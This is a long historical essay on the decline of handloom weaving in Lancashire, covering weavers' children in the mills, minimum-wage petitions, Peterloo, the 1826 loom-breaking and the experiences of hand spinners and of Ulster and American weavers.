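Daughters could follow their parents into weaving more directly than sons could, since nearly all of the first power-loom operatives were women and girls. Sons got power-loom jobs later, so a boy who left a spinning mill at eighteen often had to look for work outside cotton. He was at least young and used to regular hours when he went to a builder or a mine, whereas his father had usually left the handloom at an older age and without experience of regular hours.

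### How many went into the mills?

Factory returns from 1835 showed 37 per cent of Lancashire's twelve-year-old girls working in textile mills. Galbi thinks this is too high. The Factory Act of 1833 had banned children under nine from the mills and limited the hours of those up to twelve, which gave parents and employers a reason to exaggerate ages. Using the age pattern from 1833, Galbi puts the share at 24 per cent of twelve-year-old girls and 12 per cent of ten-year-olds. Around Manchester the uncorrected figure for twelve-year-olds was 58 per cent. Weavers' daughters in the towns may have worked in mills more often than other girls because their families were so poor, while those in the hills had no mill within walking distance.

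The census of 1851 was the first to record enough detail to follow children household by household, but it left out many children's jobs. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) compared it with age certificates and school attendance records from two cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. Tracing the children named in these records, most aged 8 to 12, showed that the census under-reported children's factory employment by a third. If the census lists 20 out of 100 weavers' children of that age as mill workers, the true number was probably about 30.

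Both firms were larger than most, and neither was in Lancashire. You and Tertzakian argue that the size of a firm should not affect how a household filled in the census, which is reasonable, though families in other districts may have filled it in differently. Their result implies that any study using the census to find out what weavers' children did would tend to show too many at home or at school and too few in the mill.

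### Work and schooling

Children worked long hours for these wages. Ellen Hootton worked from half past five in the morning until eight at night on weekdays, with an hour and a half for meals, and about nine hours on Saturday. That made 74 hours a week and left no time for a day school.

A child at home did not necessarily learn more. MyLearning's *Changes in Working Life*, a teaching resource for schools, describes weavers' children as having little education. Someone might read the Bible aloud while the family worked, and some children learned to read and write a little at Sunday school. The account is brief and general, and it gives no figures for how many could read.

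The law treated children in mills differently from those who worked at home. The Factory Act of 1833 limited younger mill children's hours and required them to attend school. Under the Factory Act of 1844, mill children aged 8 to 12 could normally work no more than six and a half hours a day, and only if they spent three hours at school. Neither act protected children who wound bobbins at home. Parliament began to restrict work outside factories and mines only with the Workshop Act of 1867, and compulsory elementary schooling came in the 1870s. By the mid-1840s, a weaver's ten-year-old may have had a better chance of regular lessons when working in a mill than at home. Children who had started work in the 1820s were too early to benefit, and most of them worked full mill hours with no schooling during the day.

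### Did the next generation do better?

In the 1830s, weavers' children who found steady work in a weaving mill earned far more than their parents. But a weaver with four power looms earned about 17 shillings a week in 1839, less than the 20 shillings that Wood gives as the average for handloom weavers in 1806, during their golden age. A father who had done well as a young man could have seen his daughter work harder than he had, under an overlooker, for less money.

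No one has followed a large group of weavers' sons through their working lives, but there is good evidence on how far sons in England generally moved from their fathers' position. Zhu (2024), in *Like Father Like Son?*, linked between 67,000 and 160,000 pairs of fathers and sons across the censuses of 1851 to 1911. Each occupation has a score for its social standing, based on which occupations people married into. The strength of the link between generations is β in

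log(son's score) = a + β × log(father's score) + other influences

The son of a man whose score was 10 per cent below average would have a score about 4 per cent below average if β is 0.4, and about 6.5 per cent below if β is 0.65.

A simple comparison of fathers and sons gives a β of about 0.4. But clerks and householders recorded some occupations wrongly, and some men were not in their usual job on census day, so fathers and sons look less alike than they were. Zhu corrects for this by using the father's occupation in a second census, since records taken ten or more years apart are unlikely to share the same error. The corrected β is between 0.6 and 0.7. This is strong evidence against Jason Long's earlier finding that Victorian England was almost as mobile as Britain in the late twentieth century.

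The result covers England as a whole, not weavers' sons in particular. Most of the sons who left the trade in the 1820s and 1830s were already adults by 1851. The scores also measure standing rather than pay. A coal hewer scores 45.6 and a farm labourer 47.3, although miners usually earned much more. A weaver's son who became a miner could have doubled or tripled his father's income with little change in his score. Low mobility in Zhu's sense therefore does not rule out a large gain in earnings, but it suggests that few weavers' sons became clerks or schoolmasters.

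### The family and the father

A child's wages could restore a weaver's family income even though his own earnings did not recover. The Oldham weaver earned 13s 9d in 1814 and 4s 6d in 1833, a fall of two-thirds. If by 1833 he had a daughter minding two power looms for 11s, together they earned 15s 6d, more than he had earned alone in 1814. But he then depended on her wages, and she might soon marry or move into lodgings.

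The budgets suggest that this kind of dependence was common. In the outworking families that Horrell and Humphries studied, the man earned only 39 per cent of the family's income in 1831–35, and 50 per cent in the next five years. Most older weavers had little prospect of moving to a better occupation. Zhu (2025), in *Rags to rags, riches to riches*, followed more than 400,000 men after 1851 and found that those who started in low-ranking occupations tended to stay in them. The correlation between a man's starting rank and his rank ten years later was between 0.61 and 0.68, and after thirty years it was still at least 0.5. These men lived in a growing economy with railways and many new kinds of work, while a handloom weaver of fifty in 1833 had fewer alternatives and less time. When his last child left home, he again had to live on what he could earn at the loom.

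## What did the weavers seek through politics, and what did they win?

For about forty years, cotton weavers asked for minimum piece rates, but they never won any that lasted. They got an arbitration law that employers could evade, a few short-lived pay increases, some charity, and several official inquiries. As petitions failed, they turned to strikes, to campaigns for the vote and, in 1826, to breaking power looms. Most could not vote, and the authorities used troops against them, but their biggest difficulty was that so many other people could do their work.

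### Arbitration and the first minimum-wage bill

In 1800 Parliament set up arbitration for the cotton trade. When a weaver and a manufacturer disagreed about pay, each named an arbitrator, and if the two arbitrators could not agree, a magistrate decided. Manufacturers found they could stall a case by naming someone who would not act. Parliament amended the law in 1804, but according to *The Industrial Revolution* the new version worked no better.

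Weavers then asked for a legal minimum wage. In a petition from about 1808, reprinted in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, they complained that wages had fallen by nearly half, often to no more than 9 shillings a week, although demand for cloth had not dropped. They blamed employers who paid different prices for the same goods, and wanted Parliament to set uniform prices for weaving each kind of cloth and revise them "from time to time". A witness who produced the petition in 1834 said that weavers were still asking for the same thing.

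Many employers agreed with the weavers. A witness told a committee in 1808 that the leading manufacturers of Bolton generally wanted a legal minimum for pay and that most of the smaller ones had petitioned for it. A manufacturer named Sudell offered to call a meeting about it in Blackburn. These employers wanted a minimum because it would stop rivals from underselling them by cutting pay.

In May 1808 George Rose, a member of the government, asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill. He weakened his case by admitting that he was acting on the wishes of the weavers and their employers and was not convinced himself. Hansard records several objections. Davies Giddy argued that high wages had drawn too many people into weaving, and that a minimum wage would encourage parents to raise still more children in the trade. Spencer Perceval, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, said that employers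 would keep only the best workmen. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and father of the later prime minister, blamed the closing of foreign markets and doubted that many employers supported the bill. Rose withdrew it without a vote.

Giddy's point was good, because the number of weavers kept rising for years even as pay fell. Perceval's was weaker, because Rose explained that the minimum would apply to a quantity of work, not a day's labour, so a slow weaver would have cost no more per piece than a fast one. Peel apparently sympathised with the weavers even though he opposed their bill. *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands* shows his name, for 30 guineas, on a list of London subscriptions towards the cost of their application to Parliament.

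The weavers struck within days. Ten thousand or more gathered in Manchester, and soldiers killed one man while clearing the crowd. Strikers went from house to house collecting shuttles so that nobody could weave. Some weavers thought the strike was a mistake. A handbill from Royton, near Oldham, which appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, argued that the war was obstructing trade, that only peace would bring relief, and that the strikers should go back to work. The strike won some pay increases, but they did not last.

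When Lancashire weavers petitioned again in 1809, Giddy compared a legal minimum to Robespierre's price controls and moved to dismiss the petition. Perceval thought dismissal too harsh. According to Hansard, the House left the petition on the table and did nothing more about it. Another committee rejected a legal minimum in 1811.

In 1812 the weavers discovered that they might not need a new law, because a statute of 1563 already allowed magistrates to set wages. They asked the magistrates to use it. Lord Sidmouth, the Home Secretary, responded by moving to repeal that part of the statute, and Parliament repealed it in 1813. Bolton weavers petitioned against the repeal. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that they and other Lancashire petitioners belonged to the only class that had written to the Commons about it, and that the House apparently did not inquire further into how the repeal would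 affect them.

### The strikes of 1818 and Peterloo

Almost a dozen trades in and around Manchester went on strike between May and September 1818. The handloom weavers joined late in the summer and asked for about a third more pay. Some manufacturers granted an increase, though trade was also recovering from the slump of 1817. Earnings at Oldham fell again in 1820. Some of the strike's leaders went to prison.

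The power-loom weavers of Stockport, many of whom had once woven by hand, struck that July for increases that the magistrates put at 50 per cent. Thomas Garside, a mill owner, refused the increases and brought in new workers from Burton-on-Trent, whom he paid at the higher rate. He seems to have been willing to pay more, but not to people who had organised against him. Crowds stoned his mill on three nights. By the middle of August the strikers had run out of money and drifted back to work.

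The strikes coincided with a campaign for parliamentary reform. Hall's *Tyranny, Work and Politics* counts at least sixteen reform meetings in the Manchester area between March and September 1818. In Oldham and Ashton, radicals also led the weavers' committees. They argued that a Parliament of landowners and employers taxed the poor, kept bread expensive with the Corn Laws and made it a crime for workers to combine. The journalist William Cobbett asked the Manchester spinners whether Parliament would have passed the laws against combinations if working men had been able to vote. People who reasoned this way saw universal suffrage as a means of raising wages.

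On 16 August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to hear the radical Henry Hunt call for reform. Many had marched in from weaving towns and villages. The magistrates sent in mounted troops to arrest Hunt, and the cavalry charged into the crowd with sabres. At least fifteen people died and more than 600 were hurt in what became known as Peterloo. Weavers were the largest group among the injured whose trades were recorded. The government backed the magistrates, and by the end of the year Parliament had passed new laws restricting public meetings and the radical press.

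### Breaking power looms in 1826

The loom-breaking in east Lancashire began on 24 April 1826, during the worst slump the weavers had yet faced, and lasted four days. According to the Open University, the crowds set out to destroy every power loom in the area without damaging other property or hurting anyone. They broke more than 1,000. At Chatterton, soldiers fired on the crowd and killed at least four people. Judges later sent some rioters to prison and others to Australia.

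Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, separates two kinds of machine-breaking. In the first, workers with no particular objection to the machine broke looms, burned hayricks or spoiled wool to make an employer raise pay or withdraw a cut, which he calls "collective bargaining by riot". At Melksham in 1738, Wiltshire weavers cut the warps in a clothier's looms because he had lowered their pay. In the second kind, workers attacked a machine because it threatened their jobs or standard of living. Even then they were often selective. Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning-jennies small enough for a cottage and smashed the larger ones that suited only factories.

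Breaking looms to put pressure on employers made sense for cottage workers. A strike was hard to enforce when people worked in hundreds of separate homes, where they could keep weaving unseen. Breaking a loom ensured that work on it stopped. It also frightened employers, who risked losing their equipment as well as a few weeks' profit. But such attacks could fail badly. In Belfast, the manufacturer Johnson was trying to force rates down between 1811 and 1814 when someone blew up his house at night. The authorities hanged two weavers. According to a local account in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, every manufacturer then paid what he liked.

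Hobsbawm puts the 1826 rising among the few large movements against machines themselves. That seems right, because most of the mill owners did not employ the people who broke their looms and so could not settle with them by paying a better rate. But the weavers did not oppose technology in general. They had woven machine-spun yarn for decades, and many used improved handlooms. They attacked the power loom as a competitor, and some manufacturers saw it the same way. In Rossendale, merchants and manufacturers had passed resolutions against it some years before. The Open University sees the rising mainly as a message to a government that had ignored years of petitions, and it could well have been both that and an attack on the machines.

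The rising failed to stop the power loom. The country probably had about 40,000 power looms by then, so the crowds destroyed between 2 and 3 per cent of them, and within a few years mills had added many times the number destroyed. Hobsbawm suggests that such attempts generally failed because employers usually installed machines when trade was good and displaced workers could find other jobs. By the time a slump made people desperate, the machines were in place and other workers had learned to run them. Machine-breaking sometimes worked elsewhere. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 kept many of them out of use for years, perhaps because many farmers were glad to be rid of them.

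In May ministers asked Parliament to let foreign corn out of bonded warehouses to bring down the price of food, so the Open University goes a little too far in saying that the government ignored the weavers' message. Large charitable collections followed, and the Select Committee on Emigration wrote that these had protected the districts from "the possible evils of riot and disturbance" as well as from hunger. Fear of more riots may have helped the weavers to get food, but it did not improve their rates.

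### How Fielden's plan would have set rates

The weavers had somewhat better access to Parliament after the Reform Act of 1832. Manchester elected members for the first time, and Oldham chose John Fielden, whose family firm ran a large power-loom mill at Todmorden. In 1833 he presented a petition from Padiham, near Burnley, whose organisers had visited 1,381 people. Hansard records that all but four of those able to work were fully employed, yet after rent, fuel and loom repairs they had about 1s 3d a head each week for food and clothing, so more work would not have solved their problem.

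Fielden and John Maxwell obtained a select committee in 1834, and the Commons reappointed it in 1835. The petitions behind it had more than 112,000 signatures. Fielden gave the committee a draft act, which *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands* reprints, and said that it followed the same principle as plans from Bolton and Glasgow. It would have set rates in four steps:

1. Parish officers would identify the largest manufacturers of each kind of cloth in their township, taking just enough firms to account for half the output, and report within 30 days what each one paid.
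2. The government would take the best-paying majority of these firms (three out of five, for example) and average their rates.
3. That average would become the lowest rate that any manufacturer in the township could pay for that cloth over the next three months.
4. The officers would then collect new figures, and the government would calculate the minimum again.

Under the draft, weavers could buy printed lists of the rates, and the government would publish the rates in its official newspaper, the *London Gazette*. The draft also covered disputes over employers evading the minimum by lengthening the piece or changing the fineness of the cloth.

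The table applies the rule to five invented manufacturers.

| Manufacturer | Rate per piece before the act | Rate in the first three months |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24d | 24d |
| B | 22d | 22d |
| C | 20d | 22d |
| D | 18d | 22d |
| E | 16d | 22d |
| Average of the three highest | 22d | 22⅔d |

The first minimum is 22 pence, so manufacturer E would have to pay 37 per cent more. Respectable employers liked the plan because firms like A and B would pay what they paid already, while the firms undercutting them would have to match B.

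In the second period the minimum rises to 22⅔ pence if A keeps paying 24. If A cuts its rate to 22, the minimum stays the same. The minimum can never fall, because nobody may legally pay less than the old one, so the average of legal rates cannot be below it. The weavers of 1808 had asked for prices that would change with circumstances, but the formula in Fielden's draft allowed no reduction in a slump. Manufacturers who could not sell cloth at the old price would have had to give out less work, switch to a new kind of cloth or break the law.

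The divided committee recommended a bill in 1835, but in July the House voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce one. The supporters included members for Bolton, Preston, Salford, Macclesfield and Belfast, all textile towns. Charles Poulett Thomson, President of the Board of Trade and a member for Manchester, led the opposition. He said that rejecting the bill at once was kinder than encouraging a delusion. John Bowring also spoke against it, but he did not vote, out of respect for the many weavers in his Scottish constituency who had petitioned for regulated wages.

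### Would a legal minimum have helped?

Hansard records two serious objections Bowring had to the bill. He thought it would drive capital out of hand weaving and give "a new premium to the power-loom". He also doubted that anyone could enforce it, because a starving weaver would accept 9 shillings if he couldn't find work at a legal rate of 10.

The first objection would have been weak in 1808, and nobody raised it in the debate on Rose's motion. Power looms were still few, and in Allen's model, until about 1820 they were too slow to compete with hand weavers earning a labourer's wage. A minimum wage that kept weavers level with labourers would therefore have done little to speed up mechanisation for about ten years.

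A rough comparison of costs suggests that the objection was much stronger by the 1830s. At Oldham in 1833 a hand weaver earned 54 pence for 63 hours. If he kept up the pace of Allen's good man, he made 2.8 pieces of printer's cloth at 19 pence each, and if he made only two, they cost 27 pence each. A power loom running at 90 picks a minute for 78 hours a week made 4.8 pieces. An operative who minded two looms for 11 shillings cost about 14 pence a piece. Allen's mill cost £45 a loom, which added about 7 pence a piece when spread over ten years with a 10 per cent return. Coal, warp dressing and the other staff probably brought the total to between 25 and 30 pence.

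Plain cloth therefore cost about the same to weave by hand as by power, or slightly less. Raising the hand rate by a third would have added 6 to 9 pence a piece, enough to send much of the work to the mills. This agrees with Symons's remark in 1839 that only very low wages kept many fabrics on the handloom. The estimate uses mill costs from before 1815, which had probably fallen since, so hand weavers may have had even less room for an increase.

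The mills were taking this work even without a minimum wage. Losing it a few years sooner might have done a young weaver little harm if it pushed him into a better trade while he could still move, but the old weavers Hickson described would have lost their only income.

In finer cloth that power looms could not yet weave, the main danger was that customers would buy less. William Gillon, a member who supported the bill, answered that weavers who worked 14 or 16 hours a day were glutting the market and would be better off working fewer hours, even if they earned no more over the year. The demand model used earlier for working hours shows when he would have been right. Suppose the legal rate rises by 20 per cent and weavers have been working 84 hours a week. If the elasticity of demand is 1, manufacturers want 17 per cent less cloth, and a weaver earns the same as before in 70 hours. If it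 is 2, they want 31 per cent less, so he works 58 hours and earns 17 per cent less.

A minimum could therefore have stopped weavers from working longer and driving the rate down, which no weaver could do alone. But this depended on manufacturers sharing out the remaining work, which Fielden's formula did not require. A manufacturer would naturally have kept his quickest and most reliable weavers, so some families would have had shorter hours for the same money, while others would have had no work at all.

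Evidence on enforcement is mixed. In Spitalfields, London's silk district, magistrates set weavers' rates by law until 1824. Bowring reported that weaving a bandana there had cost 4s 8d to 5s 3d, compared with 3s to 3s 6d in Manchester, and that much of the trade had left. Fielden's minimum would have varied between townships, so a manufacturer could have moved work in the same way. Some Spitalfields employers disagreed with Bowring, saying in a statement reprinted in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands* that a fair price for weaving did not stop people from buying silk.

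Paisley had voluntary price lists for its shawls, gauzes and trimmings. A witness told the committee in 1834 that some had lasted for two to four years. *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands* records that ten of the town's nearly 200 manufacturers had held out at first, but all had since signed. But the witness also said that employers were free to leave. Paisley's weavers were skilled and made fashionable goods, so an employer could not easily replace them. A list for plain calico would have been much harder to maintain. In Belfast, voluntary agreements had broken down repeatedly, and the weavers there concluded that only a compulsory law would work.

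A legal minimum might have slowed the fall in rates if Parliament had adopted it in 1808, when employers supported it and few machines could do the work. It would probably also have needed a limit on the number of new weavers, which nobody in the debate proposed. By 1835 a minimum could have helped some weavers of fine cloth, but many weavers of plain cloth would probably have lost their work because of it.

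### The commission of 1837–41 and the Charter

In July 1837 the Commons asked for a royal commission on the weavers, against the wishes of Poulett Thomson, who thought it would raise false hopes. By December no commissioner had visited them. Fielden presented a petition from Manchester, where visitors had found 876 families living on the earnings of 1,740 looms, each of which brought in less than 4 shillings a week. He proposed that Parliament either raise the weavers' wages or stop taxing the necessities they bought. The Commons rejected the proposal by 73 votes to 11.

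Members who opposed him disagreed about the cause of the distress. Hansard shows Poulett Thomson denying that machinery was responsible and saying that there were simply too many weavers. Others blamed the Corn Laws, which kept out cheap foreign grain. Charles Hindley, who voted with Fielden, pointed out that weavers who followed the usual advice to apply to the factories were turned away, while government agents were finding mill jobs for farm labourers. Thomas Wakley correctly predicted that the commission would take three or four years to report.

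The commission, whose leading member was the economist Nassau Senior, rejected a legal minimum wage in its final report of 1841. The commissioners thought wages depended on the demand for labour and the number of people offering it, so a law that raised the price of weaving would only reduce the amount of work. They recommended freer trade to make food cheaper, and better education to help weavers' children enter other trades. They also wanted stronger protection for people whom trade unions tried to keep out of better-paid work. They advised the weavers to leave the trade and not to bring up their children in it.

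Senior's diagnosis of the 1830s was largely correct, since the trade had too many workers. His remedies would have helped the young more than the old, and most would have taken years. The commission offered no money for moving or retraining, although many weavers could not afford even a few days without pay. *The Industrial Revolution* defends the commission on this point, arguing that hand weaving was already doomed and that helping people to leave was a matter for charity, not government. But by 1841 private charity had been trying to relieve the weavers for at least fifteen years and had never had enough money to move many of them.

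In 1837 Fielden told the Commons that its refusal to help the poor was behind the growing demand for the vote. The next year radicals published the People's Charter, which called for votes for all men, a secret ballot and annual elections. Handloom weavers were prominent among its supporters in the northern textile districts and in Scotland. The first Chartist petition had about 1.3 million signatures, and in 1839 the Commons voted by 235 to 46 not to consider it. In 1842 the Commons rejected a second petition, with more than three million signatures, by 287 to 49. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 and gave the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867, by which time only a few thousand cotton handloom weavers were left.

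### Did falling rates make weavers radical?

Historians disagree about how closely the weavers' disputes over pay were connected to their politics. Thompson called Lancashire radicalism between 1816 and 1820 a movement of weavers. Bythell treated wage disputes and political campaigns as largely separate. Hall mostly sides with Thompson and has good evidence from 1818, when the same people led strikes and reform meetings, and speakers at the meetings attacked employers and the government together.

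It is less clear that falling rates caused the radicalism. Hall identified the occupations of 33 speakers and chairmen at the reform meetings of 1818, and 11 were weavers. Weavers made up about 40 per cent of the population in parts of Lancashire, so they may have been no more likely than their neighbours to become radical speakers. Factory spinners also supported reform in large numbers, although the Manchester authorities considered them comparatively well off. Few spinners spoke in public, probably because a mill owner could dismiss and blacklist them. Weavers who worked at home could speak out more easily, so their independence may explain their prominence just as well as poverty does.

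The timing of protest does not closely match the wage figures either. In the year of Peterloo, Oldham weavers earned one and a half times what they had in 1817. In the deeper slump of 1826, weavers broke looms and did not organise another great campaign for the vote. Chartism grew fastest in bad years, but it also drew in tailors, shoemakers, miners and factory workers.

Poverty gave weavers a reason to protest, and their earlier defeats influenced what they asked for. In 1808 they wanted a wage bill, and the Royton handbill blamed the war. After Parliament refused the bill, repealed the old wage law and kept treating combinations as a crime, weavers could reasonably conclude that they needed a different Parliament.

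### Why the weavers lost

Few members of Parliament depended on weavers' votes. Manchester had no member of its own before 1832, and the Reform Act gave the vote in towns only to men whose houses were worth at least £10 a year, which excluded nearly all weavers. Landowners, by contrast, had a law protecting the price of their grain. In 1835 one member, Robinson, called a minimum wage "most absurd" but voted for it because the House had already fixed a minimum price for the people's food.

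Factory workers also had few votes, yet Parliament limited children's hours in 1833 and passed a ten-hour day for women and young people in 1847, with Fielden leading the campaign in the Commons. Their demands were easier to grant than the weavers'. Inspectors could visit a mill, and limits on children's hours appealed to members who would never have regulated a man's wages. *The Industrial Revolution* points out that the factories were also growing, which made rules for them worthwhile. The weavers wanted Parliament to set the price of labour in tens of thousands of cottages, in a trade that most members expected to disappear.

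Organising a union was legally dangerous until Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824. In the 1835 debate, Clay said that weavers were now free to combine and raise their own wages. They could combine, within limits, but their pay did not recover, partly because their workplaces were scattered. During the spinners' strike of 1818, each Manchester mill sent two delegates to a general meeting and pickets could watch the gates, whereas a weavers' committee had no gates to watch. In Belfast, weavers illegally went in groups to force people to return unfinished work to employers who paid too little.

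Economic doctrine also hardened opinion against the weavers. *The Industrial Revolution* contrasts the hostile debate of 1808 with a more sympathetic one on a minimum-wage bill in 1795. By 1835 opponents could dismiss a minimum wage as contrary to political economy without examining the details of the bill. Doctrine explains their confidence better than their success, since the enforcement problems Bowring described were real. Troops defeated the weavers in the streets in 1808, 1819 and 1826, and probably discouraged many others from protesting, but they did not determine what weavers earned in years without unrest.

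The surplus of weavers mattered most because it would have undermined anything they won by other means. Employers could ignore a strike or a price list as long as people nearby would take the yarn for less, and a statutory minimum would have faced the same pressure. The vote might have helped weavers more by getting them public money than by raising their rates. In 1833 Parliament had agreed to compensate slave-owners with £20 million for abolition, and Gillon challenged the government to offer the weavers the same. Shared among the 800,000 people said to live by weaving of all kinds, that sum would have given each £25, more than a year and a half of an average cotton weaver's earnings.

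## Did hand workers in other places and trades respond differently?

Most hand workers elsewhere responded much as the Lancashire weavers did, by staying in their trade while it still paid something. British hand spinners lost nearly all their work within about sixty years, but linen weavers in Ulster and cotton weavers in India kept theirs for much longer at very low pay. American weavers seem to have protested least, probably because many of them did not depend on weaving for a living.

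### British hand spinners

Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, spun by hand around 1770. That is almost three times the number of cotton handloom weavers in 1820. Nearly all the spinners were women and children. Many spun mainly when there was no farm work, so the loss of spinning often left them short of work for part of the year rather than wholly unemployed.

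Some economic historians, including Joel Mokyr, doubt that new technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment. Others argue that women gave up paid work during the Industrial Revolution because they preferred housework or leisure. Schneider tests these views against descriptions of women's work at three dates. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young reported spinning in more than half of the places he described, and work for women was widely available. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 the Poor Law commissioners received replies from 1,563 parishes, of which 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning, although the commissioners had not asked about it.

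Schneider also compares places that appear both in Young's books and in the 1834 replies. Young had recorded spinning in more than 40 per cent of them, and women's work was scarce in only one. In 1834 none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

This is strong evidence that the change caused hardship, but the loss of hand spinning may not explain every case. Humphries and Schneider note that arable farmers were also hiring fewer women and children. An earlier version of Schneider's study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, yet Eden found few signs of them in 1797. Machines took over cotton spinning first and wool and flax later, so the early losses probably fell on a few districts.

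Some evidence suggests that women left spinning by choice. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that in parts of the West Country in the 1790s, weaving paid so well that weavers' wives and children no longer needed to compete with the jenny. But most spinners did not live with a prosperous weaver. In Berkshire, magistrates gave labourers' families allowances to replace what they had earned from spinning. *The Industrial Revolution* says the "idler part of the women" were content with this and even destroyed their wheels. Yet even a woman willing to work hard had little reason to keep a wheel that no longer earned anything.

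Few hand spinners could take jobs in the mills. Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory spinning in the 1790s paid about twice what hand spinning had usually paid over the century, but the early mills stood beside rivers in places such as the Peak District, far from most hand spinners. They also offered few jobs to men, so a farm labourer's wife could not easily move there with her family. Even in 1851, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the textile factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of these workers were men and boys.

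English bootmaking later mechanised with much less disruption. A study of the 1851 to 1911 censuses, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), finds that 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Established bootmakers rarely lost their work, because the artisan trade shrank mainly as young men stopped entering it. In spinning, the machines created perhaps one job for every eight they destroyed, and the work disappeared too quickly for the trade to shrink just by older workers leaving and not being replaced.

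The spinners' first losses resembled the weavers'. Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* describes how buyers of yarn could already act together to hold down pay. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire in the early 1790s, machines were replacing the less skilled spinners, and buyers wanted finer thread from the rest. Because the buyers paid by the pound, spinning finer thread meant more work for the same money.

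Hand spinners could not survive on lower rates for as long as hand weavers did, because machines raised output per worker far more in spinning than in weaving. Output per worker in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. In Guest's comparison of 1823, a mill worker with two power looms wove about three and a half times as much as a good hand weaver. If a mill worker in either trade earned 11 shillings a week, a hand weaver could match the mill's labour cost by accepting about 38 pence a week, while a hand spinner would have had to accept little more than a penny. The mill also had to pay for power and machinery, which raises both figures, but the spinner's would still have been too low to live on.

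Spinning families took political action early. Crowds attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing them, perhaps the first proposal of its kind. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year, but the government did nothing for the spinners.

### Linen weavers in Ulster

Many linen weavers in Ulster, in the north of Ireland, had a small farm, and their wives and daughters spun flax for the loom. In 1825 a witness told a parliamentary committee that the Irish linen trade was "a mixture of agriculture and manufacture", as the Ulster Historical Foundation records. That same year James Kay of Preston found that soaking flax in cold water allowed machines to spin it finely. Mills in and around Belfast were soon making large quantities of cheap linen yarn.

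Gill (2022), in *The Rise of the Irish Linen Industry* (first published in 1925), explains why cheap yarn did not bring Ulster's weavers the golden age it had brought Lancashire's. The population was growing quickly, and cotton weavers undercut by the power loom were moving into linen. Cheap cotton cloth also forced linen manufacturers to lower their prices. Between 1828 and 1852 the pay for a piece of coarser cambric rose from 17 to 18 shillings, but the piece grew from 58 yards to 104, so pay per yard fell by about 41 per cent. Weavers could accept these rates because they grew some of their own food and their families had other small earnings.

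Low pay helped keep power looms out of Ulster because it gave manufacturers little reason to buy them. One manufacturer recalled that a power loom could hardly do the job more cheaply than a man who would work a handloom for a shilling a day. That is about 6 shillings a week, close to Wood's average for British cotton weavers in 1830. Lancashire cotton weavers, by contrast, had reached this level of pay after the power loom was well established.

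The potato famine that began in 1845 changed this. Thousands of weavers emigrated in the following years, and some went to the woollen mills of Bradford. Wages rose by 20 to 30 per cent in five years, and manufacturers struggled to fill orders on time. An engineer from Blackburn is said to have set up eighty power looms in 1847, and by 1852 a Leeds machine-maker had opened a branch in Belfast. Gill's figures for power looms weaving linen show how quickly Ireland then caught up.

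| | England | Scotland | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1835 | 41 | 168 | 100 (doubtful) |
| 1850 | 1,131 | 2,529 | 88 |
| 1861–62 | 2,160 | 8,510 | 4,933 |
| 1868 | 5,086 | 12,985 | 12,969 |

Low wages explain only part of the delay. In 1835 England and Scotland had about 200 power looms weaving linen, while Britain had some 100,000 weaving cotton. Linen was harder than cotton to weave by machine. Bielenberg, in *Industrial Growth in Ireland; c. 1790-1910*, adds that Ulster specialised in fine linen, which power looms began to weave only in the 1880s. Low wages may therefore have delayed the power loom in Ireland by ten or twenty years, after technical problems had already delayed it everywhere.

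Cotton weaving around Belfast is a better test of the effect of low wages, because power looms could already weave many kinds of cotton. In 1825 an Irish cotton weaver earned half as much as a Scottish one for the same piece, so Glasgow firms sent yarn to Ireland for weaving. Bielenberg reports that 12,000 to 15,000 people still wove muslin within ten miles of Belfast in 1838, about half of them for Scottish employers. The trade shrank slowly until the American Civil War cut off supplies of raw cotton in the early 1860s.

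Cheap labour did not save the weavers of southern Ireland, who mostly made coarse linen. Their trade collapsed after 1826 and, outside a few centres such as Drogheda, never recovered. Gill mentions a report of 500 idle looms at Clonakilty in County Cork. The southern weavers relied on hand-spun yarn, competed with mills making similar cloth, and in most cases had no spinning factory nearby to employ their families.

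In Ireland, as in Britain, hand spinners did worse than weavers. Pay for hand spinning fell by 90 per cent between 1815 and 1836. The census counted 516,224 textile hand spinners in 1841 and 111,771 in 1851, although death and emigration during the famine account for some of this fall. In the north, some of the women took up weaving or embroidery, and others found better-paid work in the spinning mills.

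The weavers who stayed in Ulster earned more because labour was short, at least for a time. In Lancashire, power looms could take over the work of weavers who left, but Ulster had almost none in 1850. Manufacturers responded to the higher pay by installing power looms. Hand weaving then narrowed to fine cloth, and only about 2,500 handlooms remained in Ulster by the early twentieth century. James (2006) studied some of the families who kept weaving in rural mid-Antrim and how they divided the work between men and women.

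### American handloom weavers

Mill-spun yarn increased the demand for hand weaving in the United States, as it had in Britain, and power looms began to compete with hand weavers after about 1814. *Labor and Laborers of the Loom*, a history of the trade from 1780 to 1840, contrasts the "silence" of American weavers with the distress that Bythell and Murray describe in Britain. It finds that the power loom displaced artisans who wove full time in their own workshops. Outworkers, who wove at home for a manufacturer, adapted to changes in the market and survived, because the machines improved gradually enough to give them time.

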